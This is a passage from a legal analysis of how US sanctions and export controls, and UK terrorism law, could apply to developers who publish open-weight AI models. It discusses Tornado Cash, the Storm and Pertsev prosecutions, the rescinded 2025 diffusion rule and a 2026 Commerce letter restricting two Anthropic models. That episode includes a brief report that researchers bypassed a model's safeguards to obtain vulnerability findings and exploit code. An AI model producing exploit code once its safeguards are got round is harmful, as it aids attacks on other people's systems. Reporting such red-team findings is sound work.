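The case of Virgil Griffith, an American researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, might have shown how the exemption applies to teaching. The foundation supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In 2019 Griffith asked the State Department for permission to attend a conference in North Korea on blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments. The department refused, but he went anyway. Prosecutors said that he and other speakers discussed how North Korea could use the technology to launder money and evade sanctions.

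Griffith's supporters said he had only repeated what anyone could read online. He pleaded guilty in September 2021 to conspiring to violate IEEPA, and in April 2022 a judge in New York sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine. Because of the plea, no jury decided whether the talk was exempt information or a service to the North Korean government.

The charge against Griffith is easier to understand as one about providing a service. He travelled to a sanctioned country, against official advice, to address an audience that its government had assembled. Someone who posted the same slides on a public website would have had a far stronger claim to the exemption, even if North Korean officials had read them. Similarly, a developer who publishes a manual for running its model has a much stronger claim than one who teaches the same material at a workshop for a sanctioned ministry.

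### Tornado Cash

The closest the Treasury has come to sanctioning published code is its action against Tornado Cash, a program that conceals where cryptocurrency has come from. Cryptocurrency payments leave a public trail. A Tornado Cash user could deposit 100 units of ether, the Ethereum network's currency, into a shared pool, receive a password, and later use it to withdraw the same amount to a different wallet. With thousands of people using the pool, it was very hard for an observer to match a withdrawal to its deposit. Smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on the Ethereum network, handled the deposits and withdrawals.

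Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev were among the developers who put Tornado Cash online in 2019. At first they could change its pools, but in 2020 they gave up this power in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter, remove or control at least 20 of the contracts. Criminals went on using these contracts, including the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation that has stolen nearly $1 billion in cryptocurrency. North Korea spends such money on its weapons programmes.

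On 8 August 2022 OFAC listed Tornado Cash as a sanctioned entity, along with its website and 37 of its smart contracts. Americans could no longer lawfully use the contracts, even though no company was running them. Six users sued. One, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to the Ukrainian war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him.

A trial judge in Texas ruled for the Treasury. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that the judge deferred to OFAC's broad definition of property. He also found that the organisation of token holders behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because the contracts brought in revenue.

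The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) reasoned that IEEPA lets the President block only property, which must be something a person can own, and that nobody can own a program that nobody can control or withhold from others. OFAC's own definition of property includes contracts and services, but the court found that an unchangeable smart contract was neither (BakerHostetler, *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful*, 2024). The judges accepted that the Treasury's concerns about North Korea were legitimate, and said that Congress could update the law to reach such software.

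The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. In March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list, and the following month the Texas court declared the original listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Other appeals courts can still disagree with the Fifth Circuit.

### The developers on trial

The prosecutions of the developers continued after the sanctions ended. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate IEEPA, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting* (2025). Each of those charges carries up to 20 years. Prosecutors want to retry Storm on both. Judge Katherine Polk Failla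 has postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027 while she considers his request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

The second trial could produce the first jury verdict on whether a developer of open-source code broke sanctions law through what others did with it. It will still be an imperfect guide to open-weight models, because the government accuses Storm of running a service. *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, says that he provided a service for North Korean hackers. The developers could no longer change the pools, but people could still change the website through which the pools were used and the register of relayers, middlemen who made withdrawals harder to trace for a fee. A jury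 could convict Storm for his part in that business without finding that publishing the code was a crime.

Pertsev's case took place in the Netherlands and concerned money laundering, not sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the Dutch judiciary's summary, says that he developed and maintained a tool that people used to launder more than $2 billion. The court found that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the deposits came from crime, according to a translation in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. This test should worry developers of open-weight models more than anything in the American cases, because a developer that has read the research on misuse could hardly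 deny a significant chance of it. However, Pertsev's crime concerned the money that passed through his tool, and publishing weights involves nothing obviously comparable.

Pertsev left detention in early 2025 and is appealing. The court has not announced a hearing date, but the moderator of a 2026 panel on the case hoped for one in 2027, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), a report by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Pertsev. His lawyer asks whether a programmer should be held responsible forever for code he can no longer change.

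Pertsev's defence is also contesting how much control he had. According to one spectator's account of a preliminary hearing, related in *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025), the prosecution said most transactions went through the website, which the developers may have been able to influence. The defence replied that the evidence for this came from 123 records that one relayer had collected in a single week.

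### How far the comparison goes

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot change or recall the copies, just as the Tornado Cash developers could not change the pools. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would therefore make it hard for the Treasury to sanction a published model as if it were an organisation and forbid Americans to run it.

The comparison with Tornado Cash is weaker on ownership. All its users shared the same pools and nobody could exclude anyone else, whereas each copy of a model sits on a computer whose owner can lock the copy, delete it or sell the machine. The developer may also claim rights in the weights. Meta attaches licence terms to its Llama models, and a company that sues people for breaking such terms would struggle to argue in another case that nobody owns the weights.

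*Van Loon* also concerned whether the Treasury could ban users from dealing with a piece of software, whereas a case against an American developer would concern whether the developer had supplied a blocked person. The Treasury could concede that it has no power over the copies already in circulation and still argue that the developer's download page, which the developer controls and can take down, is a service. The Berman Amendment would be a better defence than *Van Loon*, because it protects the act of exporting information regardless of who owns the copies afterwards.

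Storm's case suggests that a developer's legal risk depends heavily on what it keeps running after release. A company that only publishes weights can't control who uses them afterward. If it also sells hosted access or customer support, it can identify and refuse users of those services, and neither *Van Loon* nor the Berman Amendment is likely to excuse it for serving a blocked person.

### Listing the developer

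*Van Loon* does not stop the Treasury from listing people. The executive orders behind the Tornado Cash listing let it block anyone who has given "technological support" for the conduct they target, and the main order on terrorism contains similar words. The Treasury listed Semenov personally in August 2023 and left him on the list when it removed Tornado Cash. It can list someone without proving a crime to a jury or showing that the person meant to break the law.

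For a laboratory in China or France, a sanctions listing is a more realistic threat than a fine. The United States would have trouble penalising a Chinese company for posting a file in China, but listing the company would cut it off from American customers, banks and cloud providers.

If the Treasury sanctioned a laboratory only for publishing a model, the laboratory would have a good argument against the sanctions. The Berman Amendment bars the President from regulating the import or export of information "directly or indirectly", and freezing a publisher's assets because of what it published looks like indirect regulation. The argument would fail if the Treasury could show that the laboratory had also given a blocked group hosted access or technical help.

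### Sanctions and the test case

In the first variant, the company published the weights and knew of no terrorist user. It did not wilfully break any rule, so it could not be convicted of a crime. OFAC could in theory impose a civil penalty, because it does not need to prove knowledge. But a penalty is very unlikely, since the company had no dealings with the group, the group got its copy from a stranger, and the exemption probably covers a finished file that anyone can download.

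The second variant changes the analysis less under sanctions law than under the law on material support. After a warning that the group was using the model, the company could no longer claim ignorance, but the exemption does not depend on ignorance. A newspaper, for example, may sell copies in Iran knowing that officials there will read it. The update was also a finished file, identical for everyone, so the company would probably escape a penalty for releasing it too.

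The warning could still cause trouble in an investigation. IEEPA lets the government demand records of a transaction, under oath, before it has proved any violation, and investigators would uncover internal emails about the warning. If those emails showed that staff had designed the update to fix a problem the group had reported, the Treasury could argue that the company had enhanced the model for a blocked customer. A company that received such a warning could ask OFAC for guidance, as publishers did in the early 2000s when they wanted to edit manuscripts by Iranian authors. Amirnazmi also contacted OFAC but did not tell officials what his software did, and the courts held this against him.

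In the third variant, the company would clearly be in breach because its staff helped the group's members. In a 2003 ruling quoted in the *Amirnazmi* opinion, OFAC said that exempting a searchable database did not exempt "technical support, customer support, or any other services". IEEPA separately protects personal communications, but only those that transfer nothing of value, and expert help with an installation has value. Each exchange could count as a separate violation, so ten emails could carry a maximum civil penalty of about $3.8 million at the 2025 rate. OFAC might well treat the case as egregious because the staff knew who was asking.

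A criminal sanctions charge would require proof that the staff knew they were breaking the law. Engineers who had never heard of OFAC might avoid conviction on that charge but still be guilty of providing material support, because they knew which organisation the members belonged to.

The reverse would be true if the members had hidden their identity. Staff who believed they were helping an ordinary small business would have committed no crime under either law, but OFAC could still fine the company for every answer the staff gave.

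## Do export controls reach weights that anyone can download?

American export controls exclude most software that its maker has put online for everyone, so a developer that publishes weights usually needs no export licence, even if a terrorist group downloads them. But the Commerce Department wrote this exclusion into its own regulations and can narrow it, as it has for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun. The department has more power over weights that are still private. The letter that led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models in June 2026 was in effect for 18 days, and a similar letter might stop a company from publishing a model at all.

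### How the export rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and technology, here meaning information needed to make, install or use something. They apply to items in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign items made with American technology.

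Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. An ordinary laptop can go to a shop in Germany without a licence, but may need one if the buyer is a weapons laboratory. Part 744 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations also requires a licence when a party to the deal is on the Treasury's sanctions list under certain programmes, including the terrorism programmes.

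Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. This rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or permanent residents. The separate rules on military technology work similarly. Under those rules, a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, to four years in prison after he let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with data from an Air Force drone project.

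The penalties resemble those for breaking sanctions, including civil fines for honest mistakes.

### The published exclusion

These questions arise only if an item is "subject to" the regulations. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to them once its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section lists several ways to do this, including through libraries, at open conferences and on public websites.

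A developer that has published its weights therefore has no duty under these regulations to find out whether a downloader is in Iran or belongs to Islamic State. The exclusion gives firmer protection than the sanctions exemption for informational materials, because it expressly covers software. But it limits only the Commerce Department, and the Treasury can still apply its own rules to the same download.

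A model under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 clearly meets the condition about further dissemination. Meta's Llama 4 is a harder case, because its licence withholds rights in the multimodal models from people and companies based in the European Union. Meta could argue that limiting who may use the file is different from keeping it from the public. The Bureau is not publicly known to have challenged an open-weight release on this ground.

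A staged release, such as Z.ai's of GLM-5.3, is more cautious than publishing the weights at once, but it carries more legal risk. If an American company first shared the weights only with selected partners, the weights would be unpublished software during that stage, and the company would have to check each foreign partner against the export rules. It would not need these checks if it posted the weights for everyone on the first day.

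The older of the two exceptions covers encryption and took its present form after the lawsuits of the 1990s. Published encryption software in one category of the control list stays under the regulations unless its source code meets further conditions. For some code, these include emailing the government to say where the code is. The second exception, which followed litigation over gun files, covers files that a machine tool or 3D printer can turn directly into a firearm, or into a firearm's frame or receiver, even if the files are already on the internet.

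Neither exception covers a general-purpose model, but together they show that published files stay outside export controls only as long as the Commerce Department chooses. The gun exception is more worrying for developers because it distinguishes files that a machine executes from descriptions that a person reads, and weights are the first kind. A developer could reply that a gun file has one use, while people use models mostly to write emails and code.

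If the department wanted a third exception for weights, it could act fairly quickly, because the 2018 act largely exempts it from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules. Deciding what the rule should require would be harder. Requiring a licence for every release would come close to a ban, since no developer can vet everyone who might download the weights. Requiring developers only to notify the government before publishing, as the encryption rules do, would be much easier to obey but would do little to keep a dangerous model from a terrorist.

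### Help with weapons of mass destruction

One part of the regulations applies even to published files. *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the Code of Federal Regulations forbids Americans and American companies to "support" certain projects without a licence. These include chemical and biological weapons anywhere in the world, nuclear explosives and missiles in some countries, and military intelligence work in countries such as China and Russia.

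Support includes handing over any item, controlled or not, that the giver knows someone will use in such a project. It also includes performing any "contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such a project. The section exempts published information only from its restrictions on helping China make advanced chips, not from its general ban on helping weapons projects.

Suppose an American engineer meets a man in Turkey who she knows is making nerve gas. She gives him a free, public model on a memory stick and shows him how to run it. The file itself is outside the export rules, but she has still broken this rule twice, by giving him the file and by helping him use it.

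It is less clear whether the rule binds a company that merely publishes. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. A developer whose own tests showed that its model helps with biological weapons might therefore "know" that its work may assist somebody who is building one. But on that reading, a university press would need a licence to publish a microbiology textbook. The section's examples of support, which include financing, servicing, transporting and negotiating, all suggest help with a particular project. The rule therefore probably does not cover a publisher with no particular project in mind, though it would probably cover a developer that learned who was using its model to make nerve gas and kept fixing the faults that person reported.

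The rule would not cover the bomb in the test case. American criminal law counts an ordinary bomb as a weapon of mass destruction, but section 744.6 lists only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The company's tests on explosives therefore matter much less here than tests on biology would.

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed extending the rule to cover support for a wider range of foreign military, security and intelligence services, and clarifying what "support" means. The text in force in August 2026 did not include those changes.

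### Military technical data

The State Department runs a separate and stricter system for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. It covers weapons, including bombs and military explosives, and "technical data", the information needed to design, make or use them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the Commerce Department cannot decide whether the State Department's rules cover something.

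These rules exempt general scientific principles and information in the public domain. Their definition of the public domain lists routes such as bookstores, libraries and open conferences, but not the internet, so a developer cannot assume that posting a file online puts it in the public domain. The developer's better argument is that an ordinary model's weights, which contain no readable instructions, are not technical data about any weapon.

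That argument would fail for a company that trained a model on restricted weapon designs and published it, if the model could reproduce the designs on request. The rules also require a licence to provide a "defense service", which includes training foreigners to make or use weapons. An employee who answered a foreign customer's questions about a military detonator could break this rule without sending any files.

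### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Commerce Department has tried once to put weights on its control list. In the last days of the Biden administration, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which dealt mainly with chips but also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Bureau argued that advanced models could help people without expert training build weapons of mass destruction, and feared that they could also support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

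The control applied to models whose training took at least 10^26 computational operations. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), it also covered closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. The law firm doubted that foreign developers would comply with it, or even know about it.

Published weights were exempt, however powerful the model. Closed models less powerful than the best published one were also exempt, so the threshold could rise without government action. If a laboratory had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have become exempt. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* also describes a test for companies that took an open model and trained it further in private. The resulting model was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25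 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

This made some sense, because controlling a closed model would achieve little if a foreign government could download a better one. NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had also advised in 2024 against restricting open weights for the time being, because it considered the evidence of added risk insufficient.

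But the exemption had an odd result. A company could have published a powerful model's weights for anyone in Shanghai to download without a licence. If it had kept the model closed and sent it to one customer there, it would have needed a licence, which the Bureau would have presumed should be refused. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for leaving most open-source AI development outside export control. Few companies would have given away a model that was expensive to train just to avoid applying for a licence, so the criticism is stronger for laboratories that already planned to publish.

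No company ever had to comply with the control on weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justifies the decision on the grounds that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. The Bureau promised a replacement and told its officials not to enforce the old rule. Reed Smith (2025) notes that on the same day the Bureau still stressed its catch-all controls on end uses, in a policy statement about chips for training AI models.

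### The order against Anthropic

Thirteen months later the Commerce Department restricted two AI models without issuing a rule. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

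On 12 June, the company received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Bureau uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Bureau had often sent them to chip companies selling to China, but had never sent one this broad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted.

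The licence requirement covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

The legal basis was doubtful. The letter cited section 744.22, a regulation on military intelligence that concerns users in a defined set of countries such as Russia and China. A nurse in Canada using Fable had no obvious connection with it. The letter also cited a part of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation process that the act requires, and whether open-weight models with the same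 abilities remained unrestricted.

Anthropic's customers never received the weights, so it was doubtful that they had received an export. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order draws on the Bureau's 2016 explanation of its rules, under which potential access to technology alone did not amount to a release. The Bureau had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs, even though a determined programmer can work backwards from one to its source code. This weakens a reply Commerce might have made, that a rival can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the replies.

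Rozenshtein considered another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to use, for example, a cyberweapon. That theory fits a hosted model, since the company sends each answer to the customer, but not a downloaded model, because the user's own computer produces the answers and nobody exports them.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed its factual basis. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that nobody could release a frontier model if every such weakness justified a recall. It later reported that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. This evidence comes from the company the order restricted, but it bears on whether the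 order could have achieved its purpose.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, after the Commerce Department had weighed what he called "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models. Anthropic confirmed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), as did Lutnick on X, according to Bove (2026).

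By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government early access to future models. It had faced only the threat of a penalty, and the episode had taken less than three weeks. A government that wants changes to a model may find an export letter quicker than writing a rule. Rozenshtein called this one a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

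### Could a letter stop an open-weight release?

Suppose a company announces that it will publish a model on Monday, and receives a letter like Anthropic's the Friday before. The weights are still private, so they are subject to the regulations. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. Publishing them would also let foreigners obtain them, which a hosted service never does. Commerce could therefore easily argue that foreigners would receive the model, a claim that was very doubtful in Anthropic's case.

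The developer would rely on the published exclusion. By the time anyone in another country downloads the file, it is on a public website and outside the regulations, so no controlled export happens. A letter can impose a licence requirement only on items the regulations already cover. The special rules for encryption also help the developer, because they expressly treat putting certain software on the internet as an export, which would hardly be necessary if posting any file already counted as one.

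Commerce could argue that the exclusion for published material protects only what someone "has" already made public, so it doesn't cover the first upload. No court is publicly known to have decided this question for weights. The developer has the better argument that the first upload is covered, because the regulations list posting online as a way to publish, and requiring a licence first would make that entry nearly useless.

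If a company relied on this reading and was wrong, its executives could still face prosecution. The 2018 act also shields most of the Commerce Department's decisions from ordinary court review, so the company would probably have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, whether or not weights are speech. Without them, most companies would comply while objecting, as Anthropic did.

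A letter sent after publication is much weaker. Fable 5 had been out for three days when Lutnick wrote. If Anthropic had published the weights, and people had downloaded them at the rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, there would have been about 300,000 downloads by then. The letter would have imposed no obligations on the people who already had the weights.

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argued in September that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right points. The United States has the most direct control before release, while the weights are still on a company's own computers. After release, export controls can still restrict what the developer has not made public, such as the next version of the model or private tools for adapting it.

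Computing power is another possible point of control, because a seller or data centre can refuse to supply the equipment that a model as large as Kimi K3 needs. But export officials could not realistically stop a terrorist group from running a small modified model on a laptop.

### Chinese models

The June order did not bind developers abroad. According to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, the day after Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

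William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, sees this as an old problem. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he recalls that strict American controls on encryption, satellites and night-vision equipment encouraged buyers to look for other suppliers and other countries to develop their own products. He does not think loose controls work either, because some exports will always end up in the wrong hands.

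By July 2026 both governments were considering restrictions on open models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the Trump administration was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List to protect investment in American models. Foreign organisations on this Commerce Department list need a licence to receive American items. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 added to the pressure for restrictions, but Washington was still deciding what to do in August, according to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).

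Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American chips. It would not stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3, because a download from China is an import. Moonshot could also keep using American software that is already public. After the Commerce Department listed the phone maker Huawei in 2019, Huawei lost Google's own apps on new phones but could still use the open-source version of Android. Keeping Chinese models out of the United States would require a different legal authority, such as the 2019 executive order on foreign technology in American networks.

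Beijing could do more to limit Chinese releases than Washington can. Uren reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. On 17 July President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source, which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech, and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

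### The test case under export rules

Export controls punish the transfer, so the bombing in the test case is not part of any offence. An unlicensed email to the group would still be unlawful if the bomb had failed to go off, and a lawful release does not become unlawful because people died. A prosecutor would also not have to show that the model helped. The deaths would matter mainly because they would lead investigators to look at the company.

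In the first variant, the company broke no export rule, because the file was outside the regulations from the day of release. The stranger who altered the model also broke no export rule if he posted his version publicly. If he was in the United States and sent it privately to the group, he needed a licence, because he was exporting unpublished software to a recipient on the sanctions list.

The answer is probably the same in the second variant, because the update was as public as the original. But if the warning had said that the group was trying to make a chemical weapon, section 744.6 would be the main danger. The Bureau could tell the company that further work on the model might count as support and needed a licence, and it would not be enough for the company to reply that the update was free to everyone.

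In the third variant, the result depends on what the staff sent. Directing the members to the public manual would not break any export rule. But the regulations treat information needed to install or operate an item as technology, so a private diagnosis of a fault on the group's own machine could require a licence that the company did not have. An unreleased patch would be the clearest violation, even if it only reduced the model's memory use.

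## How far do terrorism laws reach in Britain, Europe, Canada and Australia?

Under British terrorism law, unlike American law, a person can commit a serious offence by supplying property that a reasonable person would have suspected might help terrorists, even if he suspected nothing himself. Read literally, that offence could cover a company that publishes a capable open-weight model. A prosecution on those facts is unlikely, and no British court is publicly known to have considered one. The European Union and Canada mostly require the supplier to know or intend more, while Australia accepts recklessness for some offences.

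The company in the test case is American. To compare the countries, suppose it is based in each of them in turn, and that the government there has also listed the group. Being in America would not necessarily protect the company, since Britain can prosecute foreigners for its main terrorist funding offences even when they commit them abroad.

### How Britain bans a group

The Home Secretary may ban, or proscribe, an organisation that he or she believes is "concerned in terrorism". According to Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, this covers groups that commit, prepare for, promote or encourage terrorism, or are otherwise involved in it. Jonathan Hall, a barrister, was the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who examines how these laws work, until November 2026. The Home Secretary can decide not to ban a group that meets the test, and Parliament must approve any ban. Hall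 counted 79 groups banned under the present law, plus 14 in Northern Ireland under older laws.

Once a group is banned, it is a crime to belong to it or invite support for it. It can also be a crime to express support for the group or display its symbols. A company that publishes weights and never mentions the group does none of these things. But British law also treats anything done for the benefit of a banned group as done for the purposes of terrorism, so the group's use of a model to translate its newsletter counts as a terrorist purpose. A supplier who should have suspected that use could be liable under the funding offences.

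The American list of foreign terrorist organizations excludes domestic groups, but Britain can ban them. Britain has also begun to ban groups for what they publish. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall 2026) describes two such bans. In January 2024 the government banned Hizb ut-Tahrir, a global Islamist organisation, for praising Hamas's attack on Israel, without accusing it of committing or preparing attacks. Later that year it banned the Terrorgram collective, an online network of far-right extremists, partly because its propaganda contained instructions for attackers. Ministers treated publishing those instructions as preparing for terrorism, although other people would carry out the attacks.

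The Terrorgram ban poses little risk to an ordinary AI laboratory. But the government could plausibly ban an online collective that adapted models to help attackers and published them for that purpose, because it would look much more like Terrorgram. Anyone who then joined the collective, or invited support for it, could commit a crime even if they had nothing to do with its models.

### The Palestine Action ban

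The ban on Palestine Action, a protest group that mostly targeted defence firms, has tested the limits of this power. The government banned the group in 2025 after two military planes were damaged in a break-in at the Brize Norton air base (Tobin, 2026, *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court*). The British definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property, even if nobody is hurt, when the purpose is to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political cause.

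Huda Ammori, who co-founded the group, challenged the ban. The High Court ruled it unlawful in February 2026, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in June. The UK Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal in November and has yet to rule, so the ban remains in force. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026), her barrister argued that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions as terrorism. The Home Office replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism without violence or intent to endanger life. Police have arrested more than 3,000 people since the ban, and over 700 prosecutions were due to go ahead after the June ruling, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026).

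Green (2026), in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, argues that the June ruling added broad ministerial powers to an already broad law. As a result, a banned group may now have many supporters in Britain, some of whom write software. Suppose a programmer in Bristol helped Palestine Action set up a language model for writing press releases. This would have been lawful in June 2025 but could have been a crime a month later, because it would have benefited a banned organisation.

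### Supplying property with reasonable cause to suspect

Under section 15 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, a person who provides money or other property commits an offence if he knows, or has "reasonable cause to suspect", that someone may use it for terrorism. Providing property includes giving it, lending it or otherwise making it available, with or without payment, so offering a free download could count. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

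The leading case on those words is the UK Supreme Court's *R v Sally Lane and John Letts* (2018). The defendants' son had gone to territory held by Islamic State, and prosecutors charged them under section 17 with sending or arranging to send money overseas. Section 17 covers arrangements that make property available and uses the same wording as section 15. The parents argued that they could be guilty only if they had actually suspected that the money might be used for terrorism.

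The court disagreed. The 1976 and 1984 versions of the funding offence required knowledge or actual suspicion, and the judges thought Parliament must have changed that wording deliberately in 1989. A defendant is therefore guilty if a reasonable person with the same information "would (not might or could)" have suspected terrorist use. The court denied that this was strict liability, because what the defendant knew still matters. In 2019 a jury convicted the parents over a £223 transfer they made after police warned them not to send money.

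The test is strict about whether a reasonable person would be suspicious, but he need only suspect that someone *may* use the property for terrorism. The company in the test case knew that its model gave more help with explosives than a web search would, and any developer can read the research on how easily people remove safeguards. If millions of people download the model, a reasonable person would probably suspect that one of them may use it for terrorism.

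But the same reasoning would criminalise firms that hire out vans, because terrorists have repeatedly driven vans into crowds. Hall does not discuss section 15 in his analysis of generative AI, but he thinks creating general-purpose models is too remote from terrorism to justify liability, and compares their makers to knife manufacturers. A court would probably also reject liability, by requiring a reason to suspect a particular recipient or transaction, as there was in the parents' case. Prosecutors also need consent from the Director of Public Prosecutions, and from the Attorney General if the case concerns another country's affairs. Developers in Britain depend partly on officials' restraint, because the wording of section 15 protects them less than the American requirement that support be given "to" a group.

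They could also argue that weights are not property. The act defines property to include intangible things, but English courts have long been reluctant to treat pure information as property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student who obtained an examination paper before the exam could not be convicted of stealing the information in it. A 2025 statute confirmed that digital things can be property even outside the traditional legal categories, but left courts to decide which ones qualify. A bitcoin is more likely to qualify than a file of weights, because its owner can spend it only once, while millions of people can hold identical copies of a model. The developer's copyright might count as property, but the group does not receive the copyright. The defence is plausible, though a court might not want the outcome of a terrorism trial to depend on whether the defendant sent a file over the internet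 or handed it over on a memory stick.

In the second variant of the test case, the company received a credible warning and then issued an update. The warning gave it reason to suspect a particular group, and the update made something new available to that group along with everyone else. Managers who honestly dismissed the warning could still be guilty if a reasonable person would have taken it seriously. A conviction is a real possibility here, and more likely than in the United States.

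British law also gives the company a stronger reason to go to the police. Section 38B makes it an offence to withhold, without reasonable excuse, information that a person knows or believes might materially assist in preventing an act of terrorism. A warning about a planned attack would almost certainly qualify, but it is less clear whether one that mentioned only the group's use of the model would. The act also protects people who promptly report suspicions about terrorist property on their own initiative, unless they continue their involvement after the police forbid it.

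In the third variant, staff knowingly helped members of the group run the model. Technical advice is not property, so section 15 fits badly unless the staff also sent a file. Section 17 fits better, because a jury could find that they had joined an arrangement that made a working model available to the group. The employees could well be convicted, but their employer might not be, because British law generally attributes crimes like this to a company only when sufficiently senior people commit them.

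### Are weights instruction, information or a publication?

Section 54 makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of life, to provide instruction in making or using explosives, among other weapons. Providing instruction includes making it available "generally", so publishing it on a public website is enough. The prosecution does not have to prove a terrorist purpose at the outset, but defendants have a defence if they acted wholly for some other purpose. Once they produce enough evidence to raise that defence, the prosecution must disprove it.

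The company in the test case could easily show that it published its model to attract customers or help researchers. It could also dispute that it had provided instruction, because the model file contains no lesson that anyone can read. Hall's analysis of a related training offence supports this argument, since he thinks that someone who uses a general model to train himself has not received training from another person. The case would be different if a developer built a model to teach bomb-making to terrorists. Section 54 also has little application to the third variant, because the staff gave instruction in running software, not in making bombs.

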